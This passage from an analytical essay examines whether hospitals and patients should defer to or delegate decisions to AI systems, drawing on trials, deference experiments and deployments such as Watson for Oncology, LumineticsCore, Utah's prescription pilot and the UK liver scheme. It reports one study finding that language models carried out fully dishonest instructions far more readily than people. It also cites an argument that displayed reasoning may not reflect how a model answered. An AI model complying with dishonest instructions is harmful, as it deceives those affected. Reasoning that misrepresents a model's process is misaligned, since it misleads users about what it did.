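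Detecting rare disasters takes even larger trials. Physicians watched every conversation in the AMIE study and never had to stop one for safety, which is encouraging. But if the true rate of such events is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So 100 conversations without an incident are still compatible with a rate of 3 in 100. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 conversations without an incident. The physicians also talked to each patient afterwards and corrected any errors they had noticed, so the system may have made mistakes even though no conversation was stopped.

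Average accuracy can't replace this count because it gives every kind of error the same weight, as in the sepsis example. A trial should count physicians' terrible mistakes in the same way. But different physicians tend to make different mistakes, whereas a program installed in 200 hospitals can repeat the same mistake in all of them.

Researchers also need enough patients from each group that the machine might handle badly. In a trial of 400 people, a group that makes up 5% of the participants has 20 members. If the machine is right about 16 of them, its true accuracy for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. A hospital could recruit more people from the group or keep a physician in charge of the group's care.

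The patients should come from the clinic where the machine will work, in the order they arrive, including those who turn out to be healthy. The machine should also obtain its information as it would in practice, rather than from an expert's summary. Wherever possible, the trial should measure what happens to the patients, because they care more about surviving than about whether specialists approve of their prescriptions. Specialists' ratings are useful when no better measure exists, as MYCIN's evaluation showed.

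A hospital could test a machine in stages, since it couldn't responsibly remove all its physicians to find out whether that was safe. It could first record the machine's decisions without acting on them, then let the machine act while a physician watched and could step in. Each intervention would be evidence of what would have happened without her, provided that researchers followed up to see whether she or the machine had been right. It would make sense to let the machine decide alone only after many thousands of supervised cases, and only for the kinds of patients it had already handled well.

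People without a stake in the result should run at least some of these tests. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each organised one of the major comparisons described above, and MYCIN's developers helped to evaluate MYCIN. Blinded judges guard against favouritism in the marking, but not in the choice of cases or the rules under which the humans compete.

The results of even an excellent trial apply only to the version tested. OpenAI released o1-preview in 2024, and newer models had replaced it by the time *Science* published the emergency results in 2026. Newer models are probably better on average, but an update can introduce errors that the old version never made. A hospital that had delegated a decision to a model would need to rerun its tests before each update and keep using the old version until the new one passed.

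## Experiments on when people defer and delegate

A hospital's physicians might ignore a machine that careful trials had shown to deserve authority, or follow one that the hospital had never tested. The claim that people will delegate more to a technology because it seems expert is causal, so the cleanest test would give two groups identical advice, present it as more expert to one of them, and count how often each group followed it. Some of the advice would be wrong, because people who follow a machine more often may only be following more of its mistakes. Few experiments do all of this, but several do part of it.

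### Aversion after mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments in which people could earn money by forecasting themselves or by letting a statistical model forecast for them. In the first, participants played a business school's admissions officer. They and the model used the same facts, such as test scores, essay quality and work experience, to predict how real students had ranked among their classmates. For ten forecasts with money at stake, participants had to choose in advance between their own predictions and the model's.

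Before choosing whether to bet on the model, some participants saw how it had done on 15 other students, some made 15 forecasts themselves and saw how they had done, some saw both sets of results, and the rest saw neither. Those who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, although it was more accurate than they were. The same thing happened when people ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers, a task on which the average human error was nearly twice the model's.

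Most people who saw both the model's and the humans' results saw the model do better, but they still tended to choose it less often than people who saw no results. This may be because seeing the model's mistakes lowered people's confidence in it in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing the humans' larger mistakes lowered confidence in the humans in only one. Most people who were equally confident in both chose the human. In the first experiment, the model's forecasts would have earned participants an average bonus of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own.

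### Appreciation before them

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) object to the view that the work on "algorithm aversion" shows a general distrust of algorithms. The name suggests such a distrust, and other researchers have often cited the work as proof of it. Logg, Minson and Moore gave participants identical advice and varied only its label. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, then saw an estimate of 163 pounds and could revise their guess. Half read that an algorithm had computed the estimate from earlier participants' guesses, and half read that it was the average of those guesses. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm took the average.

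Logg and her colleagues measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

Participants gave advice labelled as coming from an algorithm an average weight of 0.45, meaning that they moved 45% of the way from their first guess towards the advice. The average was 0.30 when the label mentioned people. At these averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was then advised 163 would move to 152 if the advice came from an algorithm and to 149 if it came from people. Participants also gave more weight to an algorithm's advice when they predicted the popularity of songs and whether one person would find another attractive.

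Since the advice was identical, the label must have caused the difference. The man weighed 164 pounds, so participants would have done best to accept the estimate outright, but on average they moved less than halfway toward it. The algorithm label therefore led them to neglect good advice slightly less, not to overtrust the algorithm.

Another of these experiments explains most of the apparent conflict with the earlier work. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task but did not show participants how the model had performed. 88% of people chose the model over another participant's estimate, and 66% chose it over their own. In the original experiments, too, people who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or were indifferent. People seem to expect a lot of an algorithm until they see it make mistakes, and they are more reluctant to set aside their own judgement than a stranger's.

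Newer experiments suggest that the kind of mistake matters too. People avoid an algorithm more after a blatant mistake than after an equally large one that is hard to spot, and they respond in much the same way to another person's blatant mistake. If so, aversion would protect people best against the mistakes they would notice anyway. For example, Watson's answer of Toronto to a question about US cities would have reduced people's trust in it more than an equally wrong answer that few viewers could have caught.

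Users' own expertise also affects how they use advice. Logg and colleagues recruited 70 national security professionals, most of whom worked for the US government, and 301 people from an online labour market. Both groups made three forecasts, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a certain date. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and those who received an algorithm's advice forecast less accurately than the lay people who received it. The test was small, and the groups differed in age and sex as well as training, but the result fits Meehl's complaint that clinicians make too many exceptions to a formula.

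The physician with the feverish patient is an expert, already has her own diagnosis, and may well remember the system's last mistake, all of which make people resist a machine. None of this applies to a patient who consults a chatbot at home, so the forecast that people will delegate more is much more plausible for such a patient than for the physician, even if both use the same technology.

### Machines that make moral decisions

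In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) asked about moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. Across nine studies, people objected to machines making these decisions, partly because they thought machines could neither fully think nor feel. They objected even when the decision turned out well, so a better record alone would not have satisfied them.

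Bigman and Gray also tried to make the machines more acceptable by limiting them to giving advice, making them seem more capable of experience, or making them seem more expert. These changes showed some promise, but the aversion was hard to remove. Making the machines seem more expert is unusually close to the test that the forecast needs, but the study measured whether people approved of a machine making decisions, not whether they would hand it a decision of their own.

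Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022), in *Capable but Amoral?*, measured what 428 participants did as drone operators in a simulation. Some had to shoot down a terrorist's drone on its way to a football stadium, knowing that this might kill people on the ground. Others had to deliver gas masks after an explosion at a chemical factory. They had 30 seconds to choose one of three locations. For example, the options might be an 83% chance of saving 34 people, a 51% chance of saving 87 and a 48% chance of saving 92.

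Each participant made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI. The expert or AI recommended a location to some participants, and for others it picked one that they could veto. Half of these choices favoured the surest rescue and half the largest number of people saved on average, so none was plainly wrong.

Participants rated the AI as more capable than the human expert (5.66 against 5.15) but less morally trustworthy (4.46 against 5.00). Many thought that words such as "sincere" did not apply to the AI at all. The article's summary says that they nevertheless accepted the AI's choices more often, but the figures for each decision are less clear:

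| Decision | Followed the human expert | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 48% |
| Second | 51% | 45% |
| Third | 54% | 61% |
| Fourth | 57% | 62% |

Only the differences in the last two rows are statistically significant. Averaged over all four decisions, participants followed the human 53% of the time and the AI 54%. The experiment therefore shows that people can doubt a machine's morals and still follow it as often as they follow a person, but it is much weaker evidence that they follow it more. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that reliance grew because neither expert had made a serious mistake. This fits the idea that people start to avoid an algorithm after seeing it fail.

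Whether the expert recommended or decided made no significant difference to how often people followed it. In both arrangements, participants could overrule the expert and knew that they were responsible for the outcome, so the experiment didn't test whether people mind giving up control.

Later studies have again found both a stated aversion to AI advice and a willingness to listen to it. In *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, Myers and Everett (2025) found across four preregistered studies with 2,604 participants that people were more averse to moral advice from an AI than from a human. Even participants who agreed with the AI's advice expected to disagree with it more often than with a human in future. By contrast, in four studies for a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff found no meaningful difference in how far AI and human advice changed people's decisions, including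 moral ones. People changed their minds when they found the advice helpful, whether it came from an AI or a human.

One explanation is that people say they distrust a machine's moral advice but forget this when they read a good argument. Another is that Bigman and Gray asked about machines that decide, while Wolff and Tolmeijer's group studied people who could reject what they were told. A person can consistently listen to a machine's advice and never want it to make the decision. The second explanation is more charitable, and nothing in these studies rules it out. Tolmeijer's participants rejected the AI's choice 46% of the time, so they weren't approving whatever it proposed.

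### Cues that invite people to treat a machine as an expert

A label such as "algorithm" shows people what kind of thing is advising them. Language models also display the signs people use to recognise a human expert, and designers can add or remove many of these signs without changing the accuracy of the answers.

Confident wording is the cue with the clearest evidence. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. A vaguer phrase such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect. This is causal evidence for the forecast, since removing the expression of doubt made people defer more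 and answer less accurately.

A professional title seems to work similarly. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, asked 300 people without medical training to judge answers to patients' questions. Doctors had written some of the answers, and a language model had generated the rest, which physicians had classed as accurate or inaccurate. The participants could not reliably tell the model's answers from the doctors', but they trusted the accurate AI answers more when told that a doctor had given them. A chatbot that introduces itself as a doctor might have the same effect, but a user who knows it is a chatbot may discount the title.

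More worryingly, participants found the inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and said they would be likely to follow them. The comparison can't show which feature persuaded them, because the two sets of answers differed in many ways at once, including their content, though fluent writing is an obvious candidate. Participants' stated intentions may also overstate how often they would follow the advice.

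The absence of a disclaimer is a cue. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to language models released between 2022 and 2025 and looked for any statement that the model was not a doctor or could not replace one. The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% for the 2022 models to just under 1% for the 2025 models. For models that interpret medical images, which they tested on mammograms, chest X-rays and pictures of skin, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to about 1% in 2025.

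These figures describe the products and don't measure how users responded. If people have come to rely on chatbots for medical advice over the same years, the missing warnings or better answers may have contributed. Users may also have stopped reading the warnings long before they disappeared. An experiment could settle whether warnings affect reliance by taking a set of right and wrong answers, adding disclaimers to a random half, and recording which answers people acted on.

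Many language models now also display what looks like their reasoning. Before answering, such a model generates intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, which tend to make the final answer more accurate. The product may show the user these steps or a summary of them. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this display encourages misplaced deference, because the steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer. MYCIN's replies to WHY, by contrast, showed the rules it was applying.

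Lack and colleagues argue that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" lead users to see the system as something that thinks, and so as something they could defer to. But users defer only if they also believe that it knows more or judges better than they do. As the paper points out, everyone accepts that other people can think, yet few would ask a random stranger to calculate a dose. It therefore says explicitly that displayed reasoning, though a cue that the system thinks, does not necessarily increase deference. Deference depends mostly on the belief that the machine is superior.

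The paper offers this as an argument about how deference might arise and does not test it experimentally, though it cites some suggestive evidence. In one study, some clinicians who saw AI explanations that contradicted established medical facts concluded that "the model must know something I don't". In another, people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even random ones. A third compared several kinds of explanation for skin diagnoses, including some written by a language model. Lay people became more inclined to accept wrong advice, while experienced physicians resisted it better.

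Lack and colleagues conclude that developers and teachers should discourage people from asking models for reasons, but this goes further than their evidence. Their third example suggests that the effect of explanations depends on the reader, so hiding them from everyone might protect patients but deprive dermatologists of a way to catch errors. The case for hiding them is stronger for lay users, who have little else to check an answer against.

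Lack and colleagues also describe how deference could spread beyond the tasks that justify it. Someone who learns that a system detects pneumonia well may assume that it is good at diagnosis in general, and a display that makes the system seem to think like a radiologist may encourage this inference. This is plausible, but they present it as a risk rather than a measured effect.

The experiments on wording that expresses doubt and on the doctor's title provide causal evidence for the forecast, at least for lay people and for single pieces of medical advice. The disappearing disclaimers and the argument about displayed reasoning are only consistent with it. None of this work shows that an expert manner makes people give up the power to overrule a machine, which would be the most important kind of delegation.

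### Whether people hand over the right decisions

Whether deferring more to a machine improves decisions depends on how well the person can tell when it is wrong. In the earlier example, a physician's well-judged overrides raised a machine's total from 90 correct answers in 100 to 91.5. Suppose a more authoritative display makes her overrule the machine half as often, both when it is wrong and when it is right. Her overrides now gain 2.1 correct answers and lose 1.35, so the total falls to 90.75. The same display would help a second physician, who can't tell when the machine is wrong. She overrules it in half of all disagreements, whether it is right or wrong, which brings the total down to 80. With the display, the total would rise to 85.

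Using a machine also involves more than following or rejecting its verdict, as Bean and colleagues (2026) found in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems that someone might have at home. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use one of three language models or any source they liked, such as a search engine.

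| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

The people with a model did no better than those who used other sources. The conversations show that this was partly because users often left out details the model needed, and partly because the models mixed good suggestions with bad ones, which users then had to tell apart. In many cases the model mentioned a relevant condition but the user didn't include it in her answer.

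Simply trusting the model more would not have solved these people's problem. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have accepted the bad ones too, and the model still wouldn't have known about a symptom she never mentioned. The study used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Newer models have overtaken these, and a system that asks better questions might well do better. But the study shows why a machine's score when it works alone can't predict how well people will do with its help. The models' results with simulated patients didn't predict the failure either.

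*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. The losses came mainly from decision tasks, and results were more promising for tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image. The pair tended to do better than either alone when the human was better at the task, but adding a human tended to make the results worse when the machine was better.

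A likely reason is that someone who is good at a task is also good at noticing when a machine gets it wrong. This is a problem for human oversight, because hospitals will most want to use a machine for tasks at which it beats their physicians, where the physicians' corrections are least likely to help. The result supports Millar and Kerr's suspicion of overrides. But it is an average over many tasks and users, and a particular physician may know something about her patient that the machine doesn't, so it doesn't follow that hospitals should remove the physicians.

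### Delegation and dishonesty

Delegating a task can also change how people behave. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. Several used a test of honesty in which a person rolls a die, reports the number and is paid more for a higher number. When participants reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest.

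When participants had a machine report die rolls for them, their honesty depended on how they instructed it. About three quarters remained honest when they had to write explicit rules, such as what to report when the die showed a two, but between 12% and 16% did when they only had to set a goal somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit. The researchers assigned the methods at random, so the difference in method caused the difference in honesty. The effect also appeared when people had no choice about delegating, so it can't be due only to dishonest people choosing to delegate.

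Participants could also write instructions in ordinary language for a person or a language model to carry out. They did not consistently ask the models to cheat more than they asked people to. But the models were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions, and explicit prohibitions reduced this but usually did not eliminate it. Human assistants who refuse to lie are therefore a safeguard, which people may not notice until they have replaced those assistants with machines.

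None of these studies varied how expert the machine looked, so they don't show that an expert manner leads people to delegate. But they do show that an interface can make delegation attractive for a bad reason. Someone who tells a machine to maximise profit doesn't have to tell it to lie, so she can avoid thinking of herself as a liar. Danaher counts relief from moral burdens as a benefit of delegating tragic choices, but here the burden discouraged dishonesty. A hospital manager who would never tell a clerk to exaggerate a patient's illness on a bill might tell a billing program to increase revenue without asking how.

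## What happened where such systems were put to work

When a hospital or health service relies on a machine, patients have far more at stake than people in an experiment, who usually have little to lose if the machine is wrong. The records of such systems show how much control people actually gave up and what happened afterwards.

### Watson for Oncology

After Watson won *Jeopardy!*, many people expected it to become the expert that doctors would consult first, and Millar and Kerr built their case for delegation partly on that prospect. IBM's main attempt at this was Watson for Oncology, which suggested treatments for cancer patients. In 2012, Memorial Sloan Kettering began working with IBM to train the system, according to The Daily Dot, and IBM meant it to reduce the time physicians spent reading the literature. By 2018, IBM said that it was training Watson to help with 13 cancers and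 that 230 hospitals used its oncology and genomics products (Fortune 2018).

The hospitals delegated very little to Watson. It offered options, and an oncologist chose among them. In response to criticism, Memorial Sloan Kettering stressed that treatment decisions still required a physician, Gizmodo Australia reported.

STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) drew on slides that the deputy chief health officer of IBM's health division had presented the year before. According to the slides, IBM's medical specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", mostly because of how Watson was trained. KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients* explains that IBM's engineers and the hospital's doctors had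 trained it on a small number of "synthetic" cases, meaning invented patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, STAT report finds* adds that they had also relied on the recommendations of a few specialists.

IBM called this account inaccurate and out of date, and said it had released 11 updates in the previous year, which added national treatment guidelines. According to Advisory Board (2018), Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the bad recommendations had come up while IBM was testing the system. Fortune reported that no patients came to harm. This may be partly because oncologists had to approve any treatment before a patient received it.

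One encouraging result for IBM came from a study published in January 2018, in which Watson agreed with one hospital's panel of cancer specialists on more than 90% of breast cancer treatments. But agreement is a poor measure of quality, and the study could not show whether Watson was better or worse than the panel. Suppose that each patient has one best treatment, that the panel finds it for 80 patients out of 100, and that Watson agrees with the panel on 90 of the 100. Watson then finds the best treatment for 90 patients if it is right about all 10 on whom they differ, but for only 70 if the panel is right about all 10.

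IBM later withdrew Watson for Oncology, and in 2022 it sold much of its health business.

Watson for Oncology never met Millar and Kerr's test, so its failure doesn't refute their argument. Nobody had strong evidence that it chose treatments better than the average oncologist. Hospitals around the world adopted it anyway, apparently because Watson had won a television quiz and was associated with a famous cancer centre. This supports the forecast that people will rely more on a machine that seems expert, and it is a reason to worry about that reliance. Watson's training also limited how good it could become. A system that learns the preferences of a few specialists in New York can at best reproduce them, and a hospital in Copenhagen may have good reasons to treat its patients differently.

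### LumineticsCore

LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, came with a much narrower claim and much better evidence. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that causes more than 24,000 Americans to lose vision each year. Early treatment works well, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have the eye examinations doctors recommend. The developers claimed the system could bring a specialist's diagnosis to an ordinary family practice.

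In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised an autonomous AI system solely to determine whether adults with diabetes who have never been diagnosed with retinopathy have more than a mild form of it. Clinic staff take four photographs of the patient's retinas, and take new ones if the software detects that they are not good enough. The result appears before the patient leaves, and no specialist has to look at the images, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*.

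If the system reports disease, the patient goes to an eye specialist, who can catch a false alarm. If it reports none, nobody examines the photographs, and the patient should come back in a year. The clinic therefore delegates only the decision that a patient doesn't need a specialist.

The evidence comes from a trial by Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system. They enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites and compared the system's verdicts with those of a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin, which used better photographs taken by experts. They had discussed the targets with the FDA in advance. The system had to detect more than 85% of the patients with the disease and clear more than 82.5% of those without it. They could fully analyse the results for 819 patients:

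| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| System reported disease | 173 | 65 |
| System reported none | 25 | 556 |

After statistical adjustment, the system detected 87.2% of the patients with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others, so it met both targets.

The 581 patients whom the system cleared matter most for relinquishment, since no specialist would have checked them. Of these, 25 had the disease, or about 4%. The system caught 37 of the 38 patients whose retinopathy threatened their sight, so few of the missed cases were urgent. Abràmoff and colleagues also tested the very pessimistic assumption that the system was wrong about all 40 patients whom the Wisconsin centre hadn't fully graded. It would then have detected 80.7% of cases, below the target of 85%.

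A nearly identical version had detected 97% of cases in a laboratory test. The detection rate was about ten percentage points lower when ordinary clinic staff took the photographs and the specialists had better images to judge by. A hospital that relied on the laboratory figure would have expected the system to miss about 3 in every 100 cases, when it actually missed about 13.

Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists detected between 33% and 73% of cases by the same standard. No ophthalmologists were tested in this trial, so it doesn't show that the system is better than they are. But many patients don't see an ophthalmologist. Suppose that 200 of a practice's 1,000 diabetic patients have the disease, and that half of the 1,000 see a specialist who never misses it. The specialist will find about 100 cases. If the practice photographed everyone, the system would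 find about 174. This would help only if the patients then went to the specialist, which many of them had not been doing.

The trial also shows how narrow the system's competence is. Eleven patients had a change in the optic nerve that can be a sign of glaucoma, and the system gave no warning about six of them. It wasn't built to look for glaucoma, so this is not a malfunction. But a patient who hears that an expert machine found nothing wrong with her eyes may see no need for an ordinary eye test, so calling the system an expert could harm her.

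The manufacturer accepts liability for the system by contract, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes as innovative but exceptional. The machine can't be held responsible for a missed diagnosis, so its maker has taken over part of the duty a professional would have had. The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have installed the system. A clear question, targets discussed beforehand and a trial in ordinary clinics were enough for the FDA to authorise the system without deciding whether it was an expert.

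### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot that lets an AI system legally take part in decisions to renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first such program in the country. The state promised patients with chronic conditions faster access to their medicines and hoped this would improve their care.

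The system, made by a company called Doctronic, covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). It can only extend a prescription that a licensed clinician has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days, as TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) reports that the pilot excludes high-risk drugs, and that the system checks the patient's identity and whether the drug might now be dangerous for her. It sends uncertain cases to a clinician. In return for these and other protections, Utah agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic, as long as the company keeps to its contract.

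The pilot began with physicians reviewing the system's output for the first 250 patients. It was still in this phase after the state published its first five months of results in May, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Officials and journalists had called the system autonomous from the start, but until then it had made recommendations for doctors to check.

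The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. So for every 100 requests, it recommended about six renewals that a physician would not have approved. Without the review, patients would have received those drugs. Some of the disagreements may have been harmless, for example if a physician only wanted a blood test first. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and if they saw the system's recommendation before deciding, they may have agreed with it too readily. The state's AI office has started an independent review.

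Even if none of the 250 patients in the first phase suffered serious harm, the true rate of such harm could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the same calculation as for AMIE's supervised conversations. At that rate, 100,000 unreviewed renewals would seriously harm about 1,200 people. The state could reduce that risk by limiting the system to drugs that rarely do serious harm.

The system may also lack important information about the patient. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), officials considered whether to require that the system have access to health records from the patient's regular clinic. They compared the benefits of this access with the information clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. This comparison is fair because a busy doctor may also approve a renewal after a glance at the chart. But she may remember that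 the patient looked unwell last month. If the system didn't know this, it would be a reason not to defer to the system under Lange's rule.

*Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that the clinicians who oversee medical licensing in Utah complained of being blindsided by the state's pilot of AI prescription renewals. The state had not waited for proof that the system was better than a physician. It wanted to help patients who struggle to renew prescriptions because doctors are scarce or expensive. People may delegate more to an adequate system than to an excellent one if the adequate system is available where they need it.

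### The liver allocation score

Deciding who should get the next donated liver is a moral question as well as a factual one, unlike diagnosing retinopathy. The United Kingdom has used a formula to make this decision for many adult patients since March 2018. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* presents the scheme as a way to give each liver to the patient who will benefit most, so that transplants add more years of life and fewer people die while waiting.

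The formula produces a Transplant Benefit Score for each pairing of a liver with a patient. It uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to agediscrimination.info. From these it estimates how long the patient would live with this liver and without it, counting only the next five years:

score = expected survival with the transplant − expected survival without it.

The transplant service offers the liver to the patient with the highest score. That patient's surgeons can turn it down, but they can't simply give it to another of their own patients. The most urgent cases come first, outside this ranking. The scheme mainly covers livers from donors whose brains have died, and hospitals still choose among their own patients when a donor's heart has stopped. Humans set the rule and can decline an offer, but for most livers in the scheme no human decides which patient comes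 first.

*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, a paper by the scheme's designers, reports that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years and that survival after transplants did not get worse. The longer record is less impressive. In the years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* gives yearly figures of 6% to 12% since then.

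Meanwhile, livers went to older patients more often than before. Younger patients had always waited longer, and the gap widened. An invented example shows how the five-year limit can have this effect:

| | Years without a transplant | Years with one | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient aged 60, next five years | 1.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Patient aged 30, next five years | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Patient aged 60, whole life | 2 | 12 | 10 |
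| Patient aged 30, whole life | 5 | 35 | 30 |

The formula would put the older patient first because she gains an extra year within the five-year period, even though the younger patient would gain three times as much over a lifetime. The limit has good reasons behind it, since predictions become less reliable as they look further ahead and a lifetime measure might put older patients last almost every time. But statistical skill cannot settle how much a year of life in the distant future should count, and whoever chose five years helped to decide which patients would wait longest.

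People with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a disease of the bile ducts, have complained most. They are typically diagnosed in their twenties or thirties, and a transplant is the only life-saving treatment. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) asked the transplant service to review the weight it gave to age, take quality of life into account and have independent experts check the algorithm. Patients can struggle to understand the formula that ranks them even when it is public, although Danaher's hard cases seemed to favour published formulas over opaque systems.

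The service responded by setting up a committee to monitor the scheme, updating the formula's estimates in 2022, and removing the effect of one factor, whether a patient was already in hospital, in 2023. A wider review followed. In *NLOS*, its September 2025 reply to a draft of that review, the charity PSC Support welcomed proposals to stop using age as an unadjusted variable, to give patients a tool for calculating their scores and to let them appeal. It also complained that the service had gone more than five years without making changes it had agreed to. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished the review and that work would move on to putting it into practice.

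Five years is a long time for a patient who needs a liver. A surgeon who thought she was neglecting younger patients could have changed how she chose patients in an afternoon, but the service had to change software and get many people to agree. Software can also spread mistakes widely. In September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes also introduced an untested change to the liver scheme, which affected how many patients appeared in the rankings for about a week.

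On the other hand, because one formula ranked everyone, statisticians could see how it affected younger patients. If dozens of surgeons had each slightly favoured older patients, the pattern might have been much harder to find, and there would have been no single rule to correct. The service also showed that it could take back control when it let transplant centres choose among their urgent patients for a few months in 2020, during the first wave of the pandemic.

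The liver score also counts against a simple form of the forecast. It has no fluent voice or professional title, and nobody needed to regard it as an expert before letting it make life-and-death decisions. It was attractive because it was expected to save more lives and applied the same rule to patients at every hospital.

### Whether doctors lose the skill to step in

In all these systems, a human expert is supposed to handle what the machine can't. This works only if the expert keeps her skill, and a study of colonoscopy suggested that she might lose it.

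During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection marks suspicious spots on the screen, and trials had suggested that it helps doctors find more growths. The doctor delegates only part of the search and still decides what each spot is and whether to remove it.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied how well experienced doctors at four Polish centres worked without the system after it had come into routine use. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced the system. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it. If the two groups of patients were alike,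 about six more people in every hundred left with an undetected adenoma.

The patients being compared may not have been alike. Nobody assigned them at random to colonoscopies with or without the system, so doctors may have used it for patients who were more likely to have adenomas. The detection rate may also have changed with the season or for some other reason unconnected to AI. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the difference, but it can't account for causes that nobody measured. Budzyń and colleagues concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection without it, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

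A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had the system, while they used it and after the researchers had taken it away. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

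| | Before | With the system | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The system helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their polyp detection rate was higher afterwards than before, but mostly because the doctors who had found polyps most often from the start did a larger share of the colonoscopies in the last phase. The difference almost disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed.

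The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using the system for other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors work unaided again. If so, a hospital that keeps its system would still have a problem if it broke down, because its doctors would not yet have regained their skill. The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. Some inexperienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, one of them only 14, and all the doctors had more experience by the end, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

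A longer Japanese study also found that doctors' unaided detection did not decline, and the commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal. But the study lasted three years, so gains from ordinary practice may again have concealed some loss. Together, these studies make lasting deskilling in colonoscopy look less likely than the Polish result alone did, but they don't rule out a temporary loss.

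Even a modest loss of accuracy would weaken the case for human oversight. In the earlier example, a physician who was right 70% of the time had to overrule the machine about 3.9 times as readily when it was wrong as when it was right for her interventions to do more good than harm. If reliance on the machine lowered her accuracy to 60%, she would have to do so more than six times as readily. A hospital could then cite her poor overrides as a reason to remove her, though its system had helped to cause them. It could guard against this by having its doctors treat some patients unaided and checking whether their accuracy had fallen.

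### Agents that exceed their instructions

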